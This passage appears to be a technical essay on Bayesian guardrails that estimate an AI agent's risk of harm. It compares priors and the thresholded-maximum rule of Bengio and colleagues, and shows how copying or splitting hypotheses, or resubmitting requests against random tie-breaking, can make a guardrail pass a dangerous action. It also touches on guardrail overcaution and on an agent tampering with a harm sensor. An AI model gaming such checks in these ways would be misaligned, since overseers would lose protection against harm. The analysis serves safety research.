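The absolute difference between the two estimates shrinks with more harm-free uses, and both eventually fall below any fixed harm limit above zero, but at different times. With a limit of 0.05, the guardrail needs 18 harm-free uses under the flat prior and 9 under Jeffreys' prior. With a limit of 0.001, it needs 998 and 499. The factor of two also matters if the agent will repeat the action many times. After 10,000 harm-free uses, the estimates imply about 100 and 50 harmful events in the next million uses.

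The disagreement fades quickly once harmful events appear in the data. The table gives the estimates after 1,000 uses.

| Harmful events | Flat in the rate | Jeffreys' prior | Flat in the log-odds | Flat ÷ Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | none | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.0110 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.1008 | 0.1004 | 0.1000 | 1.004 |

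When harm is rare, the ratio in the last column is close to (r + 1) ÷ (r + 0.5), so it depends on the number of harmful events and hardly at all on the number of uses. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, similarly finds that conventional priors have the most influence when few events have occurred, and that their influence persists at every sample size. This strong influence at low counts is a problem for a guardrail, which is meant to stop a dangerous action before it has caused ten or a hundred harmful events.

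The choice of prior can also reverse a comparison between two options. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a contrast agent for medical imaging that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The flat prior gives the new agent an estimated risk of 1/169, or 0.0059, and Jeffreys' prior gives 0.5/168, or 0.0030. Both exceed the old agent's 0.0015, even though the new agent's observed rate is zero.

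Winkler and colleagues then use a prior based on the old agent, with a mean of 0.0015 and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.0075. With this prior, the estimate for the new agent falls to 0.0002, well below the old agent's risk. They object that the usual default priors put half their weight on rates above 0.5, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent. The same objection applies to restarting a server. But their prior assumes that the new agent probably resembles the old one, and an unfamiliar action may have no comparable predecessor.

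The flat prior gives a higher rate than Jeffreys' prior, but a higher rate is not always the more cautious estimate. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) supports the flat prior among the non-informative candidates, but for reasons other than caution. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. The flat prior gives a higher false-positive rate, so it gives a lower chance that she has the disorder, 4.9% compared with 9.4% under Jeffreys' prior. Likewise, overestimating how often an AI monitor's alarms are false makes a real warning easier to dismiss.

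### Where Jeffreys' prior runs into trouble

Jeffreys' rule averages over the observations an experiment might have produced, so the prior depends on how the experiment was planned. Suppose one tester plans exactly 100 restarts and another plans to continue until the first harmful one. Both see 99 harmless restarts followed by a harmful one, so both likelihoods are proportional to θ(1 − θ)^99.

For the tester who fixed the number of restarts, Jeffreys' prior is the one derived above, and the estimated risk is 1.5/101, or about 0.0149. For the other tester, the expected number of restarts is 1/θ, which multiplies the Fisher information by 1/θ. The prior becomes proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), and the estimate falls to 1/100.5, or just under 0.01. Under a harm limit of 0.01, the restart would be rejected for the first tester and allowed for the second.

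Kass and Wasserman also note that if an analyst combines a fixed-length experiment with one that runs until the next event, starting from Jeffreys' prior for whichever comes first, the final posterior depends on the order. They mention a defence of this, that the choice of design may be informative. That could be true if the tester chose the plan because of something she knew about the server. In the example, though, we learn nothing about how dangerous a restart is from the testers' intentions.

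Flat priors can cause more serious errors when there are many unknown quantities, because priors that look harmless individually can together outweigh the data on a total. Suppose engineers measure 100 separate effects, each with a standard error of 1, and all the true effects are zero. The squares of the measurements will add up to about 100. With a flat prior on every effect, the posterior mean for the sum of the squared true effects is the observed sum plus 100, or about 200, although the correct value is zero.

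Jeffreys' prior can err in the dangerous direction by making the estimated variance too small. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published a problem in 1948 that involves many pairs of measurements, such as two readings from each of many sensors. Each sensor has its own unknown true value, but all share the same error variance. Applying Jeffreys' rule to all the unknowns at once adds another factor of 1/σ to the prior for every sensor, where σ is the standard deviation of the error. The prior therefore grows stronger as fast as the data accumulate, and the estimated variance converges to half the true variance.

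If the errors follow a bell curve and harm occurs when an error exceeds three true standard deviations, the probability of harm is 0.0027. With the variance halved, the estimate is about 0.00002, which is more than a hundred times too low, and adding sensors does not correct this underestimate.

Jeffreys noticed a similar fault and recommended treating unknown means separately from the other parameters. This leaves a single factor of 1/σ in the prior regardless of the number of sensors, and the variance estimate then converges to the true value. Later statisticians generalized this approach by ranking the unknowns by importance before constructing the prior. Kass and Wasserman observe that different rankings generally produce different priors, so two engineers with the same sensors and readings can still get different estimates if they disagree about which unknown matters most.

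## How does a maximum over plausible hypotheses work, and what does it guarantee?

The thresholded maximum uses posterior weights only to decide which hypotheses are plausible. Bengio and colleagues analyse it in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (final version published in 2025).

To put their committee argument into numbers, suppose twenty members hold theories that fit the data equally well. Nineteen put the probability of harm at 0.001 and one puts it at 0.5. The average is 0.026, so a guardrail with a harm limit of 0.05 allows the action. If the dissenter is right, the action has an even chance of causing harm. As long as one member has the right theory, the committee's highest estimate can't be lower than the right one.

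Taking the maximum over every conceivable theory would be useless, because some theory always predicts disaster. The rule must therefore exclude theories that the data make implausible without excluding the true one.

### Which hypotheses count as plausible

The obvious method is to keep every hypothesis whose posterior is at least α. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different rule. They rank the hypotheses from the highest posterior to the lowest and keep the one at rank n if

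P(h_n | D) ≥ α × [P(h_1 | D) + … + P(h_n | D)]

So a hypothesis's posterior probability must be at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The table shows this rule applied to five hypotheses with α = 0.2.

| Rank | Posterior | Running total | α × running total | Ranked rule | Plain cut-off at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | keeps | keeps |
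| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.11 | keeps | keeps |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.14 | keeps | drops |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.17 | drops | drops |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.20 | drops | drops |

The running total never exceeds 1, so the ranked rule keeps everything a plain cut-off at α would keep, and sometimes more. It always keeps the top hypothesis. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and α at 0.05, a plain cut-off would keep none, while the ranked rule keeps twenty. Which twenty depends on how the system breaks ties, and the paper allows any method, such as a fixed order. Tie-breaking also decides which one of the third and fourth hypotheses in the table passes, because they have the same posterior.

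For any α between 0 and 1, the set of plausible hypotheses is finite even if the list is infinite. This is because each hypothesis that passes after the first multiplies the running total of posterior probability by at least 1 ÷ (1 − α), and that total can't go above 1. For example, if the top hypothesis has a posterior of 0.5 and α is 0.05, at most fourteen hypotheses can pass, including the top one.

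The ranked rule comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a system that learns to act like a human demonstrator. The system uses the rule to select plausible models of the demonstrator, then gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The system takes the first action with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the demonstrator to choose. The harm guardrail is similarly cautious, but it takes the maximum over predictions of harm instead of the minimum over predictions of what a person would do.

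### Why the true hypothesis usually stays in the set

Suppose the true hypothesis, h\*, is on the list with a positive prior. The data come from h\*, so its posterior tends to rise. An unlucky run of observations can push it down, but the proof limits how far it can fall.

It works with the inverse of the posterior, W = 1 ÷ P(h\* | D), which grows when the true hypothesis loses weight. Let p\*(x) be the probability that h\* gives to the next observation x, and let m(x) be the posterior-weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to x. By Bayes' rule, observing x changes W to

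W_new = W × m(x) ÷ p\*(x)

Because h\* is true, x occurs with probability p\*(x). The expected value of W_new is therefore

Σ p\*(x) × W × m(x) ÷ p\*(x) = W × Σ m(x) ≤ W

where the sum runs over the observations that h\* allows. The last step holds because the m(x) are probabilities and can't add up to more than 1. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is a supermartingale.

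Suppose a coin is fair and the only rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 90% of the time. Both have a prior of 0.5, so W starts at 2. Heads lowers the posterior of the true hypothesis to 0.357 and raises W to 2.8. Tails raises the posterior to 0.833 and lowers W to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the average of 2.8 and 1.2 is 2.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of a non-negative supermartingale ever reaching a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If the price is a supermartingale, nobody can expect to profit from holding the share. The chance of the price ever rising twentyfold is therefore at most 5%, because otherwise a trader could make money on average by buying the share and selling it if the price rose that much.

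W starts at 1 ÷ P(h\*), where P(h\*) is the prior of the true hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, the chance that W ever reaches 1 ÷ (δ × P(h\*)) is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

The harm bound follows almost at once. If α is less than δ × P(h\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior of h\* always stays above α. Every hypothesis with a posterior above α passes the ranked rule, so h\* is always in the plausible set, and the maximum over that set can't be lower than the harm that h\* predicts:

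P(harm | a, h\*) ≤ max P(harm | a, h) over plausible h

This holds for every action and at every time simultaneously, even if the observations are not independent, which matters because an agent's actions influence what it observes next. The probability 1 − δ refers to the data that the true hypothesis could generate, so the guarantee fails for at most a fraction δ of possible histories, and an engineer can't tell from it whether her own history is one of those.

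The proven lower limit on the true hypothesis's posterior can hardly be improved. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true hypothesis assigns probability δ to a particular first observation and its only rival assigns it probability 1. If δ is 0.05 and the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01, there is a 5% chance that the observation occurs and the true hypothesis's posterior drops to 0.000505, just above the proven minimum of 0.0005. No later data can raise it again, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions after the first observation.

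### How small α has to be

In the folder example, each hypothesis has a prior of 0.5. With α at 0.05, the condition α < δ × 0.5 requires δ above 0.1, so the guarantee holds with probability just under 90%. Raising that to 95% would require α below 0.025.

Longer lists require much smaller thresholds. With a uniform prior over 1,024 hypotheses, each has a prior of about 0.00098. A 95% guarantee sets δ at 0.05, so α must be below

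0.05 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.000049

At that threshold, all 1,024 hypotheses are plausible before any data arrive. A hypothesis drops out only when the data have cut its weight to roughly a twentieth of its prior. The condition depends on the prior of a single entry, so dividing the list differently can change the maximum too.

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true hypothesis. They acknowledge that designers will have to estimate that prior. Nobody can know it without knowing which hypothesis is true. Estimating it is easy with a count-based prior. Under a simplicity prior, a true hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be even smaller.

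The condition can't hold for a continuous family, such as all the possible harm rates of a server restart, because each exact rate has a prior of zero and a positive α can't be below zero. The theorem covers only countable lists of hypotheses, so an engineer would first have to replace the continuum with a list of separate rates.

A small α does help with the earlier pair of hypotheses, one about actual harm and one about what a sensor records. The probability that both stay in the plausible set for as long as the sensor works approaches 1 as α approaches zero. The guardrail could therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, if the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

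### Two rules based on a product

Bengio and colleagues also analyse a rule that needs no threshold. It selects the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, then uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as the estimate. For the folder, the products are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the dangerous hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 for the benign one, so the estimate is 0.5. The dangerous hypothesis would keep determining the estimate until its posterior fell to about 0.002, far below the 0.098 at which averaging would allow the deletion.

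The guarantee for this rule belongs to the paper's results for independent draws, which require distinct hypotheses. Under these conditions, the posterior of the true hypothesis converges to 1, by a theorem that the American mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949. Once h\* has the highest posterior, the selected hypothesis h′ satisfies

P(h\* | D) × harm(h′) ≥ P(h′ | D) × harm(h′) ≥ P(h\* | D) × harm(h\*)

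where harm(h) is the probability of harm that h predicts. The first inequality holds because h\* has the highest posterior, and the second because h′ has the largest product. Dividing by P(h\* | D) shows that h′ predicts at least as much harm as h\*.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes. Suppose a coin is fair. If the competing hypothesis is that it lands heads 90% of the time, each flip adds about 0.51 on average to the log-odds in favour of the true hypothesis. If the competing hypothesis is that it lands heads 51% of the time, each flip adds only about 0.0002, so reaching the same confidence takes roughly 2,500 times as many flips. Until the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, the rule can seriously underestimate the risk. Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.5, while a false one has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts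 harm with probability 0.06. The rule selects the false hypothesis because its posterior times its harm probability is 0.054, compared with 0.05 for the true one, and so it estimates the risk as 0.06 instead of 0.5.

A related bound holds for data that are not independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the largest product divided by δ × P(h\*). For the folder with δ at 0.05, this bound is 0.25 ÷ 0.025 = 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound and recommend the thresholded maximum instead, but they say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. A system can estimate an average from a modest sample of hypotheses, but it would need about 20,000 draws to expect to see a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.000049 even once.

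### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on the task with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward strings. The task is a "bandit" problem, in which an agent tries several actions, called "arms", to learn which gives the highest average reward. Each arm has a random set of features, and its average reward is the number of those features that the hidden reward string marks as valuable. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

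Harm occurs when a reward exceeds a fixed level, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. The experimenters set this level at the average reward expected of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The agent chooses at random but favours arms with higher expected rewards, for up to 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail removes the arms whose estimated risk is too high, and the episode ends if none remain. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

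| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Probability under the true string | Almost no deaths when C is small, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | Posterior average | No deaths when C is small, frequent deaths when it is larger; usually less reward than cheating |
| Thresholded maximum | Highest probability among plausible strings | Rejects almost everything when α is near 0 and very little when α is near 1 |
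| Product rule | Probability under the string with the largest product | About as cautious as the thresholded maximum with a low α |

The guardrail that is given the true string still allows many deaths at C = 0.1 because the limit applies to each action separately. According to the paper, 25 actions that each have a 0.1 chance of causing an explosion give a 93% chance of at least one. Neither an exact estimate of risk nor a valid upper bound prevents this.

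With α close to 1, the thresholded maximum relies almost entirely on the single most probable string. The agent earns more reward at first, but at C = 0.1 it dies early so often that its total reward falls. With intermediate values of α, the results resemble those of the posterior average. Sometimes the maximum leads to more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the maximum balances safety and reward better than the average does.

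A low α is very restrictive even at the first step. The explosion level is about 4.1. Before any rewards arrive, every string is plausible if α is below 0.00098, including the one that marks all ten features as valuable. Under that string, an arm with three features has an average reward of 3 and about a 13% chance of exploding. With C at 0.1, the guardrail therefore rejects every arm with three or more features. About 57% of episodes have no other arms, so they end before the agent does anything. The posterior average would allow arms with up to four features, and about 99% of episodes have at least one of those.

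The theorem for the thresholded maximum still applies when different strings encode the same rewards. The product rule's theorem doesn't apply in that case, or when the draws are not independent, as happens here because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards. So no theorem guarantees the caution that the experimenters observed with the product rule.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no rejections or explosions. The theorem guarantees that the maximum is at least as high as the true risk at least 1 − 1,024 × α of the time, a bound that is zero or negative once α reaches 0.00098. At larger values of α, the observed frequency was well above this bound. But for arms with a true risk of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous arms, where overestimating the risk does little for safety.

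### If the true hypothesis is missing

All of these guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is on the list and has a positive prior (realizability). The bandit experiment satisfies this condition by construction. An unsigned critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that outside such settings, assuming realizability means assuming most of what the guarantee was meant to establish. Checking it would require verifying that the system's list contains an accurate model of everything relevant to harm, which is already most of the safety problem for a system that works across many domains.

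*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls realizability extremely unrealistic because the physical world is too complex for any hypothesis a computer could evaluate to describe exactly. An AI system is also part of the world it models, and it can't contain a perfect model of something more complex than itself.

The same essay shows that omitting the true hypothesis can do little damage or a lot. Suppose a system assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the system's prediction settles near one half, a tolerable approximation. But suppose the coin produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the system gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that is about to stop appearing, and it makes this mistake for twice as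 long each time.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a list of only two hypotheses, which could be that it lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands tails 90% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds between them by 9, and each tail divides the odds by 9. The odds never settle, and they become arbitrarily large in both directions. If one of these hypotheses predicted harm and α were 0.05, a lead of two flips for the other would exclude it from the plausible set. The guardrail would therefore keep switching between allowing and rejecting the same action.

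The paper notes that, for independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth when no listed hypothesis is true. This offers some reassurance about predicting the data, but much less about predicting harm. For example, if a legal archive that nobody thought of depends on the folder, the listed hypothesis that best fits the logs may be the one in which nothing uses the folder.

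The critique is right that the guarantee fails without realizability, but the maximum may still protect the folder. It needs only one plausible hypothesis that predicts at least as much harm as the truth, even for the wrong reason. For example, the billing hypothesis would block the deletion even if the real danger came from the legal archive. This protection depends on luck, and the theorem does not establish how likely it is.

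One possible reply is to make the list of hypotheses much longer. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* states the condition as "a sufficiently broad prior". Yet a broader prior usually gives less weight to each hypothesis, including the true one, so α has to be smaller. A larger number of alarming hypotheses then pass the threshold, and the guardrail rejects more harmless actions. Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda, instead relaxes the demand for an exact model. It lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions that leaves part of the world unspecified, and judges each action by the worst case in the set.

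### The problem of overcaution

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is whether anyone can limit how much the maximum overestimates harm. They point out that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that a harmless action is harmful.

The simplicity prior makes it easy to construct a false hypothesis that predicts disaster. One way is to add an exception to the true hypothesis, so that the next new action causes a disaster. If the exception takes 30 extra bits to write, the altered hypothesis has about a billionth of the truth's weight, and nothing the system has observed counts against it. That weight contributes almost nothing to an average, but if the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, α has to be below 10⁻³⁰¹, so the altered hypothesis passes easily and the guardrail rejects the action. The system then never tries the action, so it never collects the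 evidence that would refute the exception. Someone can write a similar exception for every new action.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help, since the system could learn from the mentor's actions without taking the risk itself. The imitation system of Cohen and colleagues gives this idea some support. In a toy task with about half a million models of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, they set α at 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, the system consulted the travel agent an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or about 4% of the steps on which a client wanted a recommendation, and no client quit. So even a very small α need not make a system permanently helpless if it can ask someone who knows what to do. The task was favourable, though, because the same three clients kept returning with unchanged tastes. A guardrail that has to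 judge actions nobody has demonstrated would not have that advantage.

The formal design that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 has no maximum over hypotheses. Its main theorem measures danger by the posterior, so it doesn't require the true hypothesis to be on the list, but it also gives no upper bound on the true risk. The design needs a separate assumption that a guardrail with the exact posterior would keep the added risk of a whole deployment within a set limit. Bengio and colleagues note that checking each answer individually doesn't establish this, because many individually acceptable answers could together cause serious harm.

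## Is the thresholded maximum less sensitive to copies, splits and refinements?

Copying hypotheses doesn't change a maximum taken over the whole list, because the maximum doesn't depend on how many hypotheses agree. The folder's maximum would stay at 0.5 with one benign entry or a million, and splitting either hypothesis wouldn't change it. But some hypothesis always predicts disaster, so a usable guardrail has to shorten the list first. The thresholds that do this depend on the weights of individual entries, which copying and splitting change.

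### Five rules and the average

There are several ways to shorten the list of hypotheses. A fixed cut-off keeps every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α. A relative cut-off keeps every hypothesis whose posterior is at least α times the highest posterior. The ranked rule of Bengio and colleagues compares each hypothesis's posterior with the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.

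In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) choose their set by total weight instead. Their agent adds hypotheses in ranked order until together they hold more than a fraction β of the posterior. A hypothesis therefore belongs to this "mass set" if those ranked above it hold at most β in total. The agent then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward across the set. They call the agent 95% pessimistic when β is 0.95. A guardrail can use the same set and take the highest probability of harm in it.

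The fifth rule is the product rule, which takes its estimate from the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm.

The table applies all five rules to the folder, with α at 0.05 and β at 0.95. In the first two cases, the benign and dangerous hypotheses each start with a weight of 0.5. In the last case, new logs have since ruled out the dangerous hypothesis, leaving only the benign one.

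| Rule | Full-weight benign copies | Dangerous hypothesis split into equal parts | Benign hypothesis refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | falls steadily, below 0.05 from 10 entries | 0.2505 for any number | stays at 0.001 |
| Fixed cut-off | 0.5 up to 19 entries, then no estimate | 0.5 up to 10 parts, then 0.001 | falls to 0 |
| Relative cut-off | 0.5 for any number | 0.5 up to 20 parts, then 0.001 | falls to 0 |
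| Ranked rule | 0.5 up to 19 entries, then 0.001 | 0.5 up to 19 parts, then 0.001 | falls to 0 |
| Mass set | 0.5 up to 19 entries, then 0.001 | 0.5 for any number | falls to 0 |
| Product rule | 0.5 for any number | 0.5 up to 500 parts, then 0.001 | rises to 0.5 |

The average changes in only one column, while every other rule changes in at least two. So the thresholded maximum can be less sensitive than the average to full-weight copies, but it is more sensitive to refinement, and most versions of it are also more sensitive to splitting.

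### Benign copies with full weight

Suppose there are k benign entries and one dangerous entry, all with equal priors. The logs are equally likely under every entry, so each has a posterior of 1/(k + 1). Suppose also that the guardrail breaks ties by a fixed order that puts the dangerous entry last.

With 19 benign entries, every posterior is 0.05 and passes the fixed cut-off. With 20, every posterior is 1/21, or about 0.048, and none passes. The maximum is then undefined, so the designer has to choose a fallback. Rejecting every action is safe, but it makes the guardrail useless when the list is long. Using the first entry in the ranking gives an estimate of 0.001.

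Under the ranked rule, the entry at rank n passes if

1/(k + 1) ≥ 0.05 × n/(k + 1)

which holds for the first twenty places. The dangerous entry is at rank k + 1, so the twentieth benign entry pushes it out and the estimate drops from 0.5 to 0.001. The average at that point is 0.025. A rule that is supposed to be more cautious than the average now gives an estimate 25 times lower.

The mass set fails at the same point. With 20 entries, the set must include the dangerous one, because the other 19 hold exactly 0.95 of the posterior and the set needs more than that. With 21 entries, the other 20 hold 0.952, so the set is complete without the dangerous one.

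The relative cut-off still includes the dangerous entry because that entry is as probable as the top one, however small both probabilities become. The product rule compares 0.5/(k + 1) with 0.001/(k + 1), and the first is larger for every k.

Breaking ties at random would not help much. With 99 benign entries, the ranked rule would keep the dangerous one 20% of the time, and an agent that could resubmit its request would soon get it through. Exact ties are unusual anyway. If the evidence counts slightly against the danger, so that its likelihood ratio λ is below 1, it ranks last without any tie-breaking, and the ranked rule and the mass set keep it as long as

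k ≤ λ × (1 − α) ÷ α

Here β equals 1 − α, and the right-hand side is 19 × λ. At λ = 0.9, the eighteenth benign entry removes the danger. If a small change in the evidence raises λ to 1.1, the danger ranks first, and no number of copies can remove it from either set.

The same formula shows when a maximum of this kind outlasts the average. At a harm limit of 0.05, the average lets the deletion through at ten benign entries and the ranked rule at twenty. At a limit of 0.01, however, the average holds out until the 55th entry, and the ranked rule still gives way at the twentieth. For a danger that ranks last, the maximum is the more robust of the two only if

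α < (C − h_B) ÷ (h_D − h_B)

The right-hand side is the posterior weight at which the dangerous hypothesis brings the average up to the limit. It is 0.098 for a limit of 0.05 and 0.018 for a limit of 0.01. A designer who tightens the harm limit without changing α can therefore make the maximum easier to defeat with copies than the average.

### Splitting the dangerous hypothesis

Suppose the next billing run could fall on any of next month's 20 working days, and the system lists each date as a separate hypothesis. Each hypothesis predicts the same silent logs and the same 0.5 probability of harm from deletion. They split the original weight of 0.5 equally, so each has a posterior of 0.025. The total weight on danger is still 0.5, so the average is still 0.2505.

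With m parts, each has a posterior of 0.5/m. That is at least 0.05 for up to ten parts, which is where the fixed cut-off fails. Under the relative cut-off, the benign hypothesis is on top with 0.5, a part needs 0.025, and 20 parts still pass. Under the ranked rule, the first part comes just below the benign hypothesis and passes if

0.5/m ≥ 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5/m)

This holds up to m = 19. With 20 parts, the left side is 0.025 and the right side 0.02625, so no part passes. The guardrail then reports a risk of 0.001 and allows a deletion that has a one-in-four chance of causing harm.

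With m dangerous parts, the product for each is 0.25/m, and the product for the benign hypothesis is 0.0005. The two are equal at 500 parts, and with more parts the benign hypothesis has the larger product. In the experiment by Bengio and colleagues, ties lead to rejection, including the one at 500 parts.

The mass set is the only one of the five that works at any m. The benign hypothesis has half of the weight and the set must contain more than 0.95, so it has to include dangerous parts. In general, if a group of hypotheses has at least 1 − β of the posterior, everything outside the group has at most β. The set must contain more than β, so it includes at least one member of the group, however finely the group is divided. With β at 0.95, the set includes at least part of any danger whose total posterior is 0.05 or more.

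Splitting seems a more serious problem for the maximum than copying. We can blame the problem with copies on a prior that nobody believed, but in the splitting example the prior is what a careful person would choose, half for safety and half for danger. Splitting may also be more common. There is roughly one way for nothing to use a folder and many ways for something to use it, so a system that spells out its hypotheses in detail will tend to split danger into more pieces than safety.

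An earlier rule from Bengio is even easier to defeat. It rejects an action if the product of posterior and probability of harm for any single hypothesis is above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, splitting by five billing dates is enough to avoid rejection, since each part has a product of exactly 0.05. However low the threshold, splitting into enough parts keeps every product from exceeding it. Bengio considers the most serious error in such a system to be a missing mode, a highly probable hypothesis that the neural network overlooks, but splitting can hide a danger just as effectively when the network has overlooked nothing.

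Philosophers have raised a related objection to *de minimis* principles, which allow a decision-maker to ignore sufficiently small risks. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that such a threshold either leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as a person's sure death, or can't be used by agents with ordinary limits on information and reasoning. A version of this objection applies to a guardrail with a fixed cut-off. If a hundred hypotheses each have a weight of 0.01 and all predict certain harm, then harm is certain, but no hypothesis reaches a cut-off of 0.05. The ranked rule and the mass set handle this case properly because each always keeps the top entry. The ranked rule fails only if a heavy benign hypothesis ranks above the harmful ones.

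### Splitting the benign hypothesis

Shared-weight splits of a benign hypothesis have the opposite effect. They can bring a dangerous hypothesis into the plausible set but never remove one.

Dividing the benign hypothesis doesn't change the posterior of any other hypothesis on the list. Under the relative cut-off, the highest posterior on the list stays the same or falls, so the cut-off does too. Under the ranked rule, the parts of the benign hypothesis can move down the ranking but not up, so the total weight ranked above another hypothesis, which decides whether it enters the mass set, can't rise. The fixed cut-off doesn't change. Any other hypothesis that was included therefore stays included, and the maximum can't fall unless the divided hypothesis was the one that set it.

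Splitting a hypothesis can raise the thresholded maximum a great deal, though. Suppose that after further logs, the billing hypothesis has a posterior of 0.03 and the benign one 0.97. Neither the relative nor the ranked rule keeps the billing hypothesis, so both give 0.001. Dividing the benign hypothesis into two halves lowers the relative cut-off from 0.0485 to 0.024, so the billing hypothesis passes and the estimate jumps to 0.5. The ranked rule gives 0.5 only when the benign hypothesis is divided into at least 33 equal parts, because the billing hypothesis then ranks first. The posterior average is 0.016 in every case.

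This extra caution can be useful. In the earlier case, the product rule chose a false hypothesis over the true one by 0.054 to 0.05. Splitting the false hypothesis into two equal halves cuts each product to 0.027, so the rule switches to the correct estimate. But this is luck, because the split adds no information about the server. The guardrail would reject a deletion only because someone distinguished two kinds of retired program.

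### Refinement

In a refinement, the parts also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose the billing date passes, no program opens the folder, and the new logs rule out the billing hypothesis. Only the benign hypothesis remains, with a 0.001 probability of harm. It covers two situations. In 99.8% of cases, nobody will miss anything. In the other 0.2%, the folder holds the only copy of a contract, which someone will need with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.998 × 0 + 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001.

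Before the refinement, every rule gives 0.001. Afterwards, with α at 0.05, the contract case is far too improbable to pass the threshold, so only the harmless case remains and the estimate falls to zero. With α at 0.002 or below, the contract case passes and the estimate rises to 0.5. The mass set also gives 0.5 when β is at least 0.998. The product rule gives 0.5 regardless of α and β, because the harmless case has a product of zero.

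Adding detail to the hypotheses changes the estimate again. With α at 0.001, the fixed, relative and ranked rules all give 0.5. If we then divide the contract case by whether someone will need the contract, each half has a weight of 0.001 and one predicts certain harm, so the estimate becomes 1. If we divide the harmful half again, equally, by whether a lawyer or an accountant will need the contract, each part has a weight of 0.0005. Neither passes the threshold, so the estimate falls to 0. (The mass set with β at 0.999 and the product rule both stay at 1 here.) The same beliefs about the folder have produced estimates of 0.001, 0.5, 1 and 0, while the average stayed the same.

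If hypotheses are refined until each one describes everything that will happen, the probability of harm under each is either 0 or 1. The average still works, because it adds up the weight of the hypotheses in which harm occurs. The product rule gives 1 for every action that could cause harm. The thresholded rules give 1 if any single harmful hypothesis has enough weight, and 0 otherwise. With a thousand equally probable hypotheses, one of them harmful, the ranked rule at α = 0.05 keeps twenty, and has a 2% chance of keeping the harmful one if it breaks ties at random.

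So the maximum needs hypotheses that stop at some level of detail and leave the rest to chance. The causal models that Bengio and colleagues defined in 2026 do this. Each consists of equations and separate noise variables, which supply independent randomness. But a modeller could replace a noise variable with a fixed setting and list one model for each setting, and the maximum over the new list could be quite different. Nothing in Bengio and colleagues' design depends on what is left to chance in this way, because the design has no maximum.

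A natural place to stop refining the hypotheses might be to include whatever the system could still find out and treat the rest as noise. On this view the jump to 0.5 is correct, since someone could open the folder and look for the contract. This rule is sensible for deciding what to check, but it seems less suitable for estimating risk. What a system could find out depends on its tools and how long it keeps looking, so the estimated risk of a deletion would depend on them too.

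### What it would cost to ignore the weights

Copying or splitting hypotheses cannot change the plain maximum, so returning to it would avoid any trouble that thresholds cause. However, Cohen and Hutter mention experiments from 2003 in which an AI system that always planned for the worst outcome did more harm than good. The plain maximum also has a theoretical drawback.

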